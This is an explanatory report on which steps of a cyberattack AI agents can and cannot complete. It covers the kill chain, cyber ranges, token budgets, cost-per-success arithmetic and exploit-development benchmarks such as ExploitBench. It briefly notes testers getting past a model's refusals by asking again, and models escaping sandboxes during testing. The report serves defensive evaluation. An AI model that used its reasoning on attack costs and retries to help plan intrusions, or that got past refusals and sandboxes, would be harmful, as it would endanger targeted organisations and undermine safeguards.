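# Which steps of a cyberattack AI agents still fail at, however much the attacker spends

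## The steps of a cyberattack and what it means for one to be out of reach

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into someone else's computers and then steal from them, spy through them, hold them to ransom or break them. The attacker usually has to complete several steps, mostly in a fixed order, and these require very different skills, such as finding a flaw in a program and persuading an employee to open a file. Language models can now carry out many of these steps with no person directing them, and government institutes and security companies publish measurements of how far they get. The results are uneven, and a model may complete one step for a few dollars but fail at the next however much the tester spends.

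### One intrusion from start to finish

Harrow Pumps is a hypothetical company that makes control equipment for water utilities and employs four hundred people. A criminal group wants money from it.

The group first chooses a target. It picks Harrow because the company could afford a ransom and because its website and job advertisements reveal a good deal about the software it runs. The group then needs a way in, which usually means finding a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that can be used to break its security. If the software's maintainers do not know about the flaw, it is a zero-day, and no fix exists. Once they have published a fix, it is an n-day, and it works only against systems whose owners have not yet installed that fix. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, that the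 time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days. Harrow is three weeks late in patching a server that its staff use to work from home, so the group can use an n-day.

Once the group knows about a vulnerability, it has to build an exploit, a working program or input that uses the vulnerability to do something the system should forbid. When the exploit works against Harrow's server, the group has initial access, an outsider's first foothold in the network.

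The foothold gives the intruders an account that can read a few files and change almost nothing, so they look for higher privileges, ideally those of an administrator. They also move from the first server to other machines on the same network, which is called lateral movement, until they reach the ones that hold product designs and backups. They have to stay undetected throughout. Harrow has software that raises alerts and a contractor who reads them, and one alert read in time could end the operation. The last step is the payoff, in which the group copies the designs, locks the company's files and demands payment. Another attacker with the same access might have read the company's email for a year or tampered with the equipment.

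There are two standard descriptions of this sequence. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin), a paper from the defense company Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven phases and calls the sequence a kill chain, a term taken from US military targeting. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalog of what real attackers do, sorted by their reasons for doing it. The current version has 15 such reasons ("tactics") and 227 techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The two descriptions map onto Harrow's bad month roughly as follows.

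| Step | Kill chain phase | ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Finding a flaw | No phase of its own | Resource development |
| Building an exploit | Weaponization | Resource development |
| Initial access | Delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control | Initial access, execution, persistence, command and control |
| Gaining higher privileges | No phase of its own | Privilege escalation, credential access |
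| Lateral movement | Actions on objectives | Discovery, lateral movement |
| Staying undetected | No phase of its own | Stealth, defense impairment |
| Taking money or data, or causing damage | Actions on objectives | Collection, exfiltration, impact |

The same list applies to attackers who use AI. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them work at larger scale.

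Hutchins and colleagues used the word "chain" because an attacker must get through every phase, so a defense that stops one phase stops the attack. By the same logic, a single step that AI agents could not do would be enough to stop a fully automated attack. Some steps can be avoided, though. A group that has bought an employee's password may need no exploit at all, and Hutchins and colleagues note that an intruder can exploit the users instead of the software. A person can also do the one step the agent cannot, then hand the work back. The NCSC expected roughly this in May 2025, when it judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and thought skilled people would have to remain involved.

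### Agents, tools and budgets

An agent is a language model that works through a task on its own by using tools, reading the results and choosing the next action. The tools are mostly the ones human security testers use. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes one such set-up at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The agents got an objective, a network connection and a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing software. They got no login details for the target network and no further instructions. Runs last hours or days, and a model can hold only so much text in view at once, so testers often add a tool that condenses the earlier history.

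Each run has a budget, a limit that testers may set in turns (rounds of action and result), hours, dollars or tokens. A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word, that developers use to measure and price the use of a model. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

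The price of tokens depends on the model. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are Chinese models that anyone can download. Because some runs fail, a success costs more on average than a single run. Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive abilities and worked with AISI on the March study, proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten runs cost $85 each and two of them work, the cost per success is $425.

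### Three kinds of test

The simplest kind of test is a capture-the-flag challenge, an isolated puzzle in which the agent gets one well-defined problem with a known solution. AISI has a suite of 96, covering skills such as cryptography, attacks on web applications and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). It uses 70 of them for comparisons over time. Of those, 18 suit a technically trained person with little security background, and 8 would normally take someone with more than ten years' experience. Puzzles are useful for showing which skills a model has, but they are poor evidence about whole attacks because somebody has already found the problem worth working on and given it to the agent.

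A cyber range is a simulated network for testing multi-step attacks. According to *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a range tests whether an agent can organize a whole chain of attack, which separate puzzles cannot test. AISI's range "The Last Ones" is a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. An agent's score is the number of steps it completes, which gives some idea of where it got stuck. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) argues that evaluations in general should show which parts of the work agents can and cannot do, as well as rank them by final success.

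However, ranges tend to leave out the same features of real attacks. When AISI compared open and closed models in mid-2026, its ranges began at the point of initial access, had no active defenders and did not penalize an agent for setting off alerts. A good result on these ranges is therefore evidence that an agent can carry out the middle steps of an attack, but much weaker evidence that it can get in from outside, and almost no evidence that it can stay hidden from people who are looking for it.

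The third option is to test an agent on real products under controlled conditions. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, and gives the agent a concrete objective but no planted flaw to find. This is the closest of the three to what a capable attacker faces when looking for zero-days, but failures are harder to interpret because the tester no longer knows, as with a puzzle, that a solution exists. There may be nothing to find, or nothing that any human could find either. This is especially true of a hardened target, which is a system with current patches, strong settings and several layers of protection. Successes also need careful interpretation. In one FrontierCyber case, an agent broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the sandbox that would normally have contained the damage was switched off.

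How capable a model looks depends on the kind of test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested one OpenAI model on all three kinds. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 isolated challenges at least once, averaged a 59% success rate on multi-stage scenarios, and solved 86 of 226 challenges against real products. These figures are also not directly comparable, because solving a challenge at least once is a more generous standard than an average success rate.

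Most published measurements of this sort come from models whose safeguards against misuse were off or had little effect. Public versions of the leading closed models refuse many requests for help with attacks, and their developers can monitor accounts and ban users. AISI met few such obstacles in its tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. The measurements therefore show what a model can do, which is often more than an ordinary customer could get it to do. They don't measure how far safeguards limit real attackers.

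### Why a test records a failure

Suppose an agent attempts a step and the result is zero. There are at least four possible reasons.

The step may be possible but expensive. The agent might succeed in only one run out of fifty, or only after a hundred million tokens, but repeated attempts would eventually work. In AISI's March study, agents completed about 8% of the tasks only when the testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Expense protects a target as long as breaking in costs more than the target is worth to the attacker, but this protection weakens as tokens get cheaper and models need fewer of them.

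An agent may also fail a step because the test stopped too early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the range The Last Ones until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. A tester who had capped every run at 10 million would have concluded that the range was beyond all of them. If the success rate is still climbing when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. As with an expensive step, more spending would have led to success, but a tester's budget cap does nothing to deter a real attacker. Small test budgets used to do little harm, because older models soon stopped making progress anyway. AISI and Irregular found that frontier models since November 2025 could make productive use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical evaluations allowed, so a low score at a small budget is now weaker evidence of an agent's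 limits than it was.

A third possibility is that the model lacks the ability. This report calls a step a capability wall if a given model fails it at every budget tested, with no sign that more spending would help. The evidence for a wall is that success stays flat as the budget grows, and the extra tokens go into runs where the agent has already made a fatal mistake, followed a dead end or met a problem it cannot solve with any amount of computation. A zero at a single budget does not establish a wall. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved nothing at Elite, the top difficulty level of Irregular's FrontierCyber, but its runs may have ended too soon.

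Even when an agent can't get past a step however much the attacker spends, the reason can be unclear. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that one can't tell from such a result whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The difference matters to defenders because a person who occasionally corrected the plan might fix a planning problem, but would help much less with a lack of security skill.

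The fourth reason is an outside constraint, meaning something a step needs that spending on computation cannot supply, such as a person's cooperation, physical access or a second chance after detection. The intrusions that Lockheed Martin's response team saw between 2004 and 2010 arrived mostly by email attachment, website or USB device, so somebody generally had to open, visit or plug in something. More computation may produce a more convincing email, but the recipient still decides whether to open it. Attackers also get few second chances. AISI gives a model ten separate runs at The Last Ones, but an attacker has only one Harrow Pumps to try, and its contractor may remember an earlier attempt. Hutchins and colleagues stressed that every repeated attempt gives defenders something to recognize next time. Most ranges have no employees to persuade and no defenders to alarm, so test scores seldom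 reflect failures of this kind.

### Walls have dates

A capability wall applies only to a particular model on a particular date. The clearest example so far began in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small and weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports results for three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, at median costs that Zorz puts at $429 and $168 respectively. Anyone who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol could reasonably have suspected a wall that the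 later models showed did not apply to them.

This result is also limited, because a configuration mistake in the range's router gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended, and no person or AI system was responding to the intrusion. It shows that network controls that stopped one model did not stop its successors, but it does not show how the successors would have fared against a security team.

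Which steps are out of reach also depends on the model. In mid-2026 AISI put the best downloadable models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones in cyber ability, with the larger gap on ranges. A step that the best closed model can do may therefore stay temporarily out of reach for an attacker limited to downloadable ones. AISI cautioned that the figure was not a prediction of how soon downloadable models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made that April.

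## How spending turns into success, and when it stops doing so

An attacker whose agent has failed at a step can spend more by restarting the agent from the beginning or by letting a single run go on for longer. Simple arithmetic shows how much restarting helps, but testers have to measure how much a longer run helps. The main evidence on longer runs is the March 2026 study by AISI and Irregular.

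### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of completing a step each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, so that one outcome has no bearing on the next. The agent fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If an attempt costs c dollars, the expected cost per success is c/p. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses the same ratio to compare language models in general. At $10 an attempt, the formulas give these figures:

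| Success rate per attempt | Cost per success | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of one success | Cost of those attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 | 5 | $50 |
| 5% | $200 | 59 | $590 |
| 1% | $1,000 | 299 | $2,990 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | 2,995 | $29,950 |
| 0 | No price is enough | No number is enough | No price is enough |

The average cost per success is a slightly optimistic budget. If each attempt costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, the average is $200, but an attacker who spends $200 on 20 attempts has a 36% chance of failing every time. When the success rate is low, an attacker needs about three times the average to be 95% sure of at least one success.

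An attack that rarely succeeds can therefore still be cheap. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes a challenge built around the incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme. A leading model solved it in only 1.7% of runs, but each run cost $3.81, so a success cost $224. Irregular argues that testers should treat such a challenge as practically solved, which seems right for any attacker who is free to keep trying.

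An attacker can also spread attempts across many targets. Anthropic reports that GPT-5 examined 2,849 smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain) and found two previously unknown flaws, at a total cost of $3,476. Each flaw cost only about $1,700 to find, even though fewer than one contract in a thousand turned out to have one that GPT-5 could detect.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* points out that better models may need fewer iterations per attempt, succeed more often, or both, which lowers the cost per success. A model that halves the cost per attempt and doubles the success rate cuts the cost per success to a quarter. But if the success rate stays at zero, cheaper attempts still produce no successes.

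### Attempts that fail for the same reason

The formula assumes that the attacker knows p for the specific step and target. In practice, people only have an average over many test tasks, which can be badly misleading. Fresh runs don't influence each other, but they use the same model against the same target, so if the model misunderstands how a program works in one run, it will probably misunderstand it in the same way in the next.

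*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the simplest example. A model always fails half the tasks in a set and always solves the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts that two tries at each task will solve 75% of them. Two tries actually solve 50%, and more tries would not raise that share. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove more generally that putting the average rate into the formula gives an upper bound on the share of problems solved, and that the true share is lower whenever some problems are harder than others. With enough attempts, the true share approaches the fraction of problems the model has any chance of solving.

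A few attempts per task can't reveal where that ceiling is. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper about checking systems for flaws, constructs two sets of tasks with the same average success rate, 10%, and the same correlation between attempts. In the first set, every task has some chance of success, though often a small one. In the second, about 53% of the tasks have a 19% chance of success per attempt and the rest have none. The paper's formulas imply that five attempts at each task would solve about 35% of the first set and 34% of the second, a difference too small for any ordinary test to detect. A hundred attempts would solve about 90% of the first set and 53% of the second, and further attempts would not raise the second figure.

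This bears on a public disagreement from April 2026, which followed AISI's report that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, put the cost at $12,500 per attempt, or $125,000 for all ten. He compared cybersecurity to proof of work, in which cryptocurrency miners compete by spending computation. In his view, defenders are safe only if they spend more tokens looking for exploits than attackers do.

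The programmer antirez replied that the mining analogy fails because a miner who keeps searching is guaranteed to find an answer eventually. Repeated runs of a language model, he argued, use up the meaningfully different paths it can take, and after that the limit is the model's intelligence. His example was a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that can be found only by connecting several separate facts about the code. He argued that a weak model could run forever without connecting them. He tried this himself but doesn't say how many runs he did, so his evidence that a weak model's chance of success is actually zero is thin.

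The difference between them is whether p is small or zero for a given model and flaw. Breunig's rule holds where p is small. Where p is zero, spending more tokens on the same model won't help, and the attacker needs a better one. Agents' average progress on a cyber range doesn't show whether p is small or zero for any particular step.

### What longer runs buy

In their joint study, AISI and Irregular each tested leading models released through November 2025 on some of their own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both far above usual practice. Both also gave the agents a tool for condensing their earlier history. Larger budgets raised success rates for both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more.

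AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustrative example, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. If the trend continued, the next five points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the five after that another 100 million. A logarithmic curve therefore means diminishing returns. AISI wrote of its April results on The Last Ones that models kept making progress at every budget tested. Breunig read those results as showing no sign of diminishing returns, which is a stronger claim than AISI made.

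Success on a single task doesn't rise as smoothly with spending as the average does. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million would have produced no successes on those tasks. In later work, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. Each increase in budget therefore lets agents complete longer tasks. For current frontier models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length of task that a model completes 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14.

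Runs of this size are cheap. AISI's cost about $10 on average. Irregular's cost under $1 for easier challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 for a few.

Cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget for each run grows. With a very small budget, almost no runs succeed, so each success is expensive. A larger budget brings more successes, until most of the runs still going will fail however long they continue. Suppose that tokens cost 20 cents per million and every run uses its whole budget. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time at 10 million tokens, 20% at 20 million and 25% at 50 million, its cost per success is $40, $20 and $40 respectively. Of these three budgets, the attacker spends least per success by stopping each run at 20 million tokens and starting a new one, even though longer runs succeed more often.

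In another of Irregular's challenges, which combined lateral movement with an n-day, the success rate was 4.16%. The average run cost $40.18, so the cost per success was $965, almost all of it spent on failed runs. Successful runs cost only $7.15 each because they stopped at the goal, while failed runs continued to the limit of 1,000 turns. Cutting every run off earlier would probably have lowered the cost per success a good deal.

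AISI acknowledges that the joint study's samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to establish exact success rates, and that the testers could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. As a follow-up, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a numerical test for whether a curve has flattened. The test compares the score at the full token budget with the score at half of it, and classes the remaining growth as weak if it is less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens.

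The threshold for continued growth was low. Each model had 355 runs, five on each of 71 tasks, and two extra successes in the second half of the budget were enough to meet it. The result is good evidence that these models had not reached their limit at 50 million tokens, but it gives little indication of how much more they could achieve with a larger budget.

McFadyen and colleagues found that two of the five models had leveled off on The Last Ones by 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had little left to gain because it had already completed most of the steps. A flat curve can mean either that a model is too weak to complete the remaining steps or that few steps remain.

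The same study also compared spending a fixed budget on one long run with splitting it across ten shorter ones. The comparison didn't include cyber tasks, and the closest benchmark was TerminalBench, a set of practical command-line tasks. Ten runs solved 72.0% of those tasks at least once, while a single run with the same total budget solved 65.7%. The ten runs did better only once their combined budget reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens, because with less than that, none of them got far enough. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget and sometimes did worse. An attacker facing a long step would therefore probably do better to lengthen runs first and repeat them later, though nobody has published that comparison for intrusions.

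### When tokens are the only limit

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Heelan (January 2026) asked which parts of an attack would soon depend only on how many tokens an organization could spend. He had built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and had them write exploits for a zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code, in six scenarios with different protections and goals. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

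Heelan gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens each, at about $30 a run with Opus 4.5. Most scenarios took less than an hour. The hardest took GPT-5.2 about 50 million tokens, a little over three hours and $50, or nearer $150 counting the other agents running in parallel. As he made the tasks harder, using more tokens kept producing solutions, and he reached the limit of his budget before he reached the limit of the models' ability. He cautions that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and that the agents got around the protections through gaps that human experts already use, without inventing any general way to defeat them.

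From this he concluded that a task must meet two conditions for success to depend only on the number of tokens spent. First, the agent must be able to search for a solution by itself, with suitable tools and enough basic competence for its decisions to move the search forward. Second, it must be able to check an answer quickly and accurately without human help. Writing an exploit meets both conditions unusually well, because an exploit either performs the forbidden action or fails to.

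Making many attempts helps only if someone can pick out the good one. In an example from *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance*, 1% of an agent's proposals are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct proposals and 1% of the wrong ones. Only 48% of the proposals it accepts are correct, because wrong proposals are so much more common. AISI found the largest gains from extra tokens in fields where agents can check their own work, such as programming, mathematics and cyber tasks. On a medical benchmark, every model's score leveled off within the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated answers raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, by 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and by 9 when it did not. In their cyber tests, the agents always learned whether they had completed the task.

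Heelan's third condition is that the agent can do its searching offline, before it touches the real target. The criminals targeting Harrow Pumps could buy the same remote-access product that Harrow uses, fail against their own copy a thousand times and use only the attack that works. But they can't buy a copy of Harrow's whole network or practise against the contractor who reads its alerts. Some of the search then has to happen on the live target, where one wrong action may get the intruder noticed and thrown out. Heelan lists initial access through an exploit, lateral movement, keeping access and stealing data as steps that need some searching on the live target.

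Paying for more attempts helps less and less when each one risks detection. Suppose each attempt at a step has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of getting the intruder caught, and otherwise changes nothing. An intruder who keeps trying until one or the other happens will succeed 5 times out of 15, or a third of the time. If p is the chance of success on each attempt and d is the chance of being caught, the chance of eventual success is p/(p + d). Once the attacker can afford many attempts, paying for more barely increases that chance. Repeated attempts don't change p or d, but a better AI model or more rehearsal could raise p or lower d.

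Heelan said he had learned less about these steps from his experiments, but he did not claim that agents would fail at them. He thought it would be odd if the steps proved impossible for models that can automate ordinary software work. He suggested that an early sign of progress would be companies selling agents that run production networks without human help, since those agents must also avoid actions they can't undo. He knew of no company that had fully automated that work.

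Agents have since moved through whole networks in test ranges, but mostly with no defenders to remove them. Without defenders, lateral movement is like an offline problem, because a mistake only uses up tokens. Evasion scores, covered in a later section, are better evidence about Heelan's exception.

### A chain of ten steps

An attack works only if every step succeeds. For example, if an agent completes each step of a ten-step attack 90% of the time and gets one try at each, it completes the whole attack with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. Three independent tries at each step raise its chance of passing a single step to 99.9% and its chance of completing the attack to 99%, while at most tripling the number of attempts.

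Now suppose that one of the ten steps allows only one try, and that the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding even after all the rehearsal the attacker can arrange. Retries can bring success at the other nine steps as close to certain as the attacker likes, but the chance of completing all ten against that target never rises above 50%, however much the attacker spends. If the single-try step is a capability wall, with a success rate of zero, the attack fails and the money spent on the other nine steps is wasted, unless the attacker finds a way around it.

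The limit applies to a single target. A group that doesn't care whom it robs can move on to the next company, and has a 75% chance of getting into at least one of the two if the outcomes are independent. An attacker who specifically wants Harrow's designs can't switch targets. Irregular similarly considers cost per success a poor guide when detection has serious consequences or a failed attempt closes the way in.

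Small improvements in reliability at each step can greatly raise the completion rate of a long chain. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI reported on completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the same model completed it in six of ten. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, which they surely aren't, these results would imply success rates of about 96% and 98% per step, so a gain of two points per step would be enough to double the completion rate.

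### How little a zero proves

An agent that fails all ten of its attempts at a task may still have a true success rate of about one in four. The usual way to set an upper bound on that rate is to ask how high it could be before ten straight failures became very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance of less than 5%, the bound is the solution to (1 − p)^10 = 0.05, which is p = 26%. The table gives this 95% bound for other numbers of attempts, along with the lowest cost per success consistent with it, again at $10 an attempt.

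| Attempts, all failed | Total spent | True success rate could be as high as | Cost per success could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $50 | 45% | $22 |
| 10 | $100 | 26% | $39 |
| 100 | $1,000 | 3% | $339 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | 0.3% | $3,343 |

When every attempt fails, the upper bound on the success rate is close to 3/n, where n is the number of attempts, as long as there are more than a handful. A cost per success below roughly a third of what the tester spent is therefore implausible. Irregular asks testers to report that spending because a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. The $10,000 failure makes a cost per success below about $3,300 implausible, while the $2 failure rules out almost nothing.

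Failures in a test, however many, apply only to the model, budget and tools that the tester used. A thousand failed runs that each stopped at 10 million tokens are no evidence about what happens at 50 million. AISI reports that no model had completed its second range, Cooling Tower, until the newer version of Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. The earlier failures did not apply to this version, even though the model's name had not changed.

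Some scoring rules make weak evidence that a model can't do a task look stronger. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs, to exclude lucky successes. That is reasonable for comparing generations of models, but an attacker needs only one success. A task with a true success rate of 20% would miss the two-of-five standard about 74% of the time, yet at $10 a run, one success would cost the attacker $50 on average.

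No amount of testing can prove that a success rate is exactly zero, and *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* makes the same point about ceilings in general. But a very low rate can stop an attacker with a limited budget just as zero would. At $10 an attempt, a success rate of one in a billion means each success costs $10 billion on average, for as long as the price and the model stay the same.

### Telling a capability wall from a short test

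The following questions help when a test reports that an agent failed a step.

1. How many runs were there, and what did they cost in total? If the runs cost $300 altogether, a cost per success of $100 or so is still possible, and most attackers could pay that.

2. Was the agent still making progress when the budget ran out? The success rate alone can't answer this for a step with no successes, because it is flat at zero until the first one. Partial progress is more useful, such as the number of range steps completed at half the budget and at the full budget. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 of The Last Ones, which AISI reported, looks more like a wall than a run that is still advancing when it ends.

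3. How did the failed runs end? An agent that stops in the middle of useful work has probably run out of budget, while one that keeps offering the same answer has run out of ideas. On three benchmarks in mathematics, medicine and software engineering, McFadyen and colleagues found that at least 92% of the unsolved runs ended in repeated answers. On TerminalBench, more than a third ended because the tokens ran out.

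4. Could the test itself have made the curve flat? Turn limits, timeouts and poor handling of earlier history can all stop an agent that had more to give. A flat result that survives a change of tools is much better evidence of a wall.

5. Did the attempts fail in different ways? If all of them went wrong at the same point, the low success rate is probably real for that model, but buying more of the same attempts is unlikely to help. The 95% bound also becomes less informative if a shared fault in the set-up caused every failure.

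6. Has any person or other model completed the step under the same conditions? If not, it may be impossible for everyone. The success of two GPT-6 models on AISI's Zero Energy range established that the task was possible and that GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there were specific to that model.

7. Would a real attacker get as many tries as the agent did? Where one mistake ends the operation, the useful figure is the chance of success on the first live attempt. An agent that needs ten tries in a test may have the ability and still fail nine times out of ten against a company that is watching.

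## Turning a known flaw into a working exploit

An attacker who knows about a vulnerability still has to build an exploit for it. The best AI agents now do this so well that one of the two main public tests has become too easy for them. That test, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), gives an agent a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and the agent tries to gain as much control as it can. The other test, *ExploitGym* (2026), covers hundreds of flaws in many different programs. OpenAI reported the following scores in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model.

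| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | – | 70% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| V8 flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% | – | – |

Both OpenAI models ran without the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers. The table may understate what Anthropic's models can do today, because Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which finds vulnerabilities better than its predecessor, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

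ExploitBench gives full marks for a flaw only if the agent gets V8 to run code the agent chose. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, so it did this on all 41 tasks, in at least one of five attempts at each. But the flaws and their fixes are public, and the model may have seen them in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this may have inflated the score. It describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different V8 flaw and used that one.

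OpenAI built the third test in the table to get around this problem. It contains 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate fell to 39%, which is probably a better guide than 100% to how it would do against a newly published flaw. Even this figure is hard to interpret, because some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution at all, so nobody knows the highest possible score. The result also doesn't depend only on the flaws OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit.

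### From a crash to running code

The criminals in the Harrow Pumps example want to run their own commands on the server that staff use to work from home. Knowing about the flaw in that server is not enough to let them do this.

Triggering a flaw means giving the program an input that makes it misbehave, usually by crashing. A crash proves that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it, but it only interrupts Harrow's service until somebody restarts the server. The attacker has partial control once the misbehavior is predictable enough to let them read or change some of the program's memory at will. The last stage is code execution, in which the program runs the attacker's instructions with its own permissions.

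Engineers put protections between these stages because they expect attackers to keep finding flaws in any large program. A sandbox confines one component to its own area of memory, so an attacker who controls that component can't touch anything else. Another common protection puts a program's contents in unpredictable places in memory each time it starts, so an attacker who can change memory doesn't know which part to change. Operating systems also separate ordinary users from the kernel, the core that controls the whole machine. Getting past each of these protections takes extra work, and often a different skill from causing the crash, so an agent can be very good at crashing programs and still be useless for breaking into them.

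Many earlier tests counted a crash as a success. Lee and Brumley objected that this leaves out the hard part. They divided exploit development into 16 capabilities, and software checks each one.

### Where models stopped in spring 2026

The 16 capabilities fall into five tiers: reaching the flawed code, triggering the flaw, gaining control inside V8's sandbox, gaining control outside it, and taking over what the program does. The agent gets a short description of the flaw, the source code and the official fix, but no working example of an attack. Lee and Brumley tested nine models in early 2026, with V8's usual protections switched on. Each model got three runs of 300 turns on each of the 41 flaws. For each tier, the table counts the flaws on which a model got at least that far in any of its three runs.

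| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Control outside it | Code execution | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
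| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

The first column is a weak measure of skill, since an agent that has the official fix can read where the flaw is. Results drop most sharply when agents have to escape the sandbox. Four public models gained control inside it on ten or more flaws, but only GPT-5.5 escaped, on two. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, escaped on 21 and went on to run its own code on 18 of those.

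Lee and Brumley also ran a second version of the test, in which automatic prompts urged the agent to keep going or wrap up. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws across the two versions combined. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley to verify.

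Mythos Preview's 123 runs in the first version cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw on which it achieved code execution. Google's bounty program offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws. GPT-5.5's runs cost about $6,300 and never achieved code execution.

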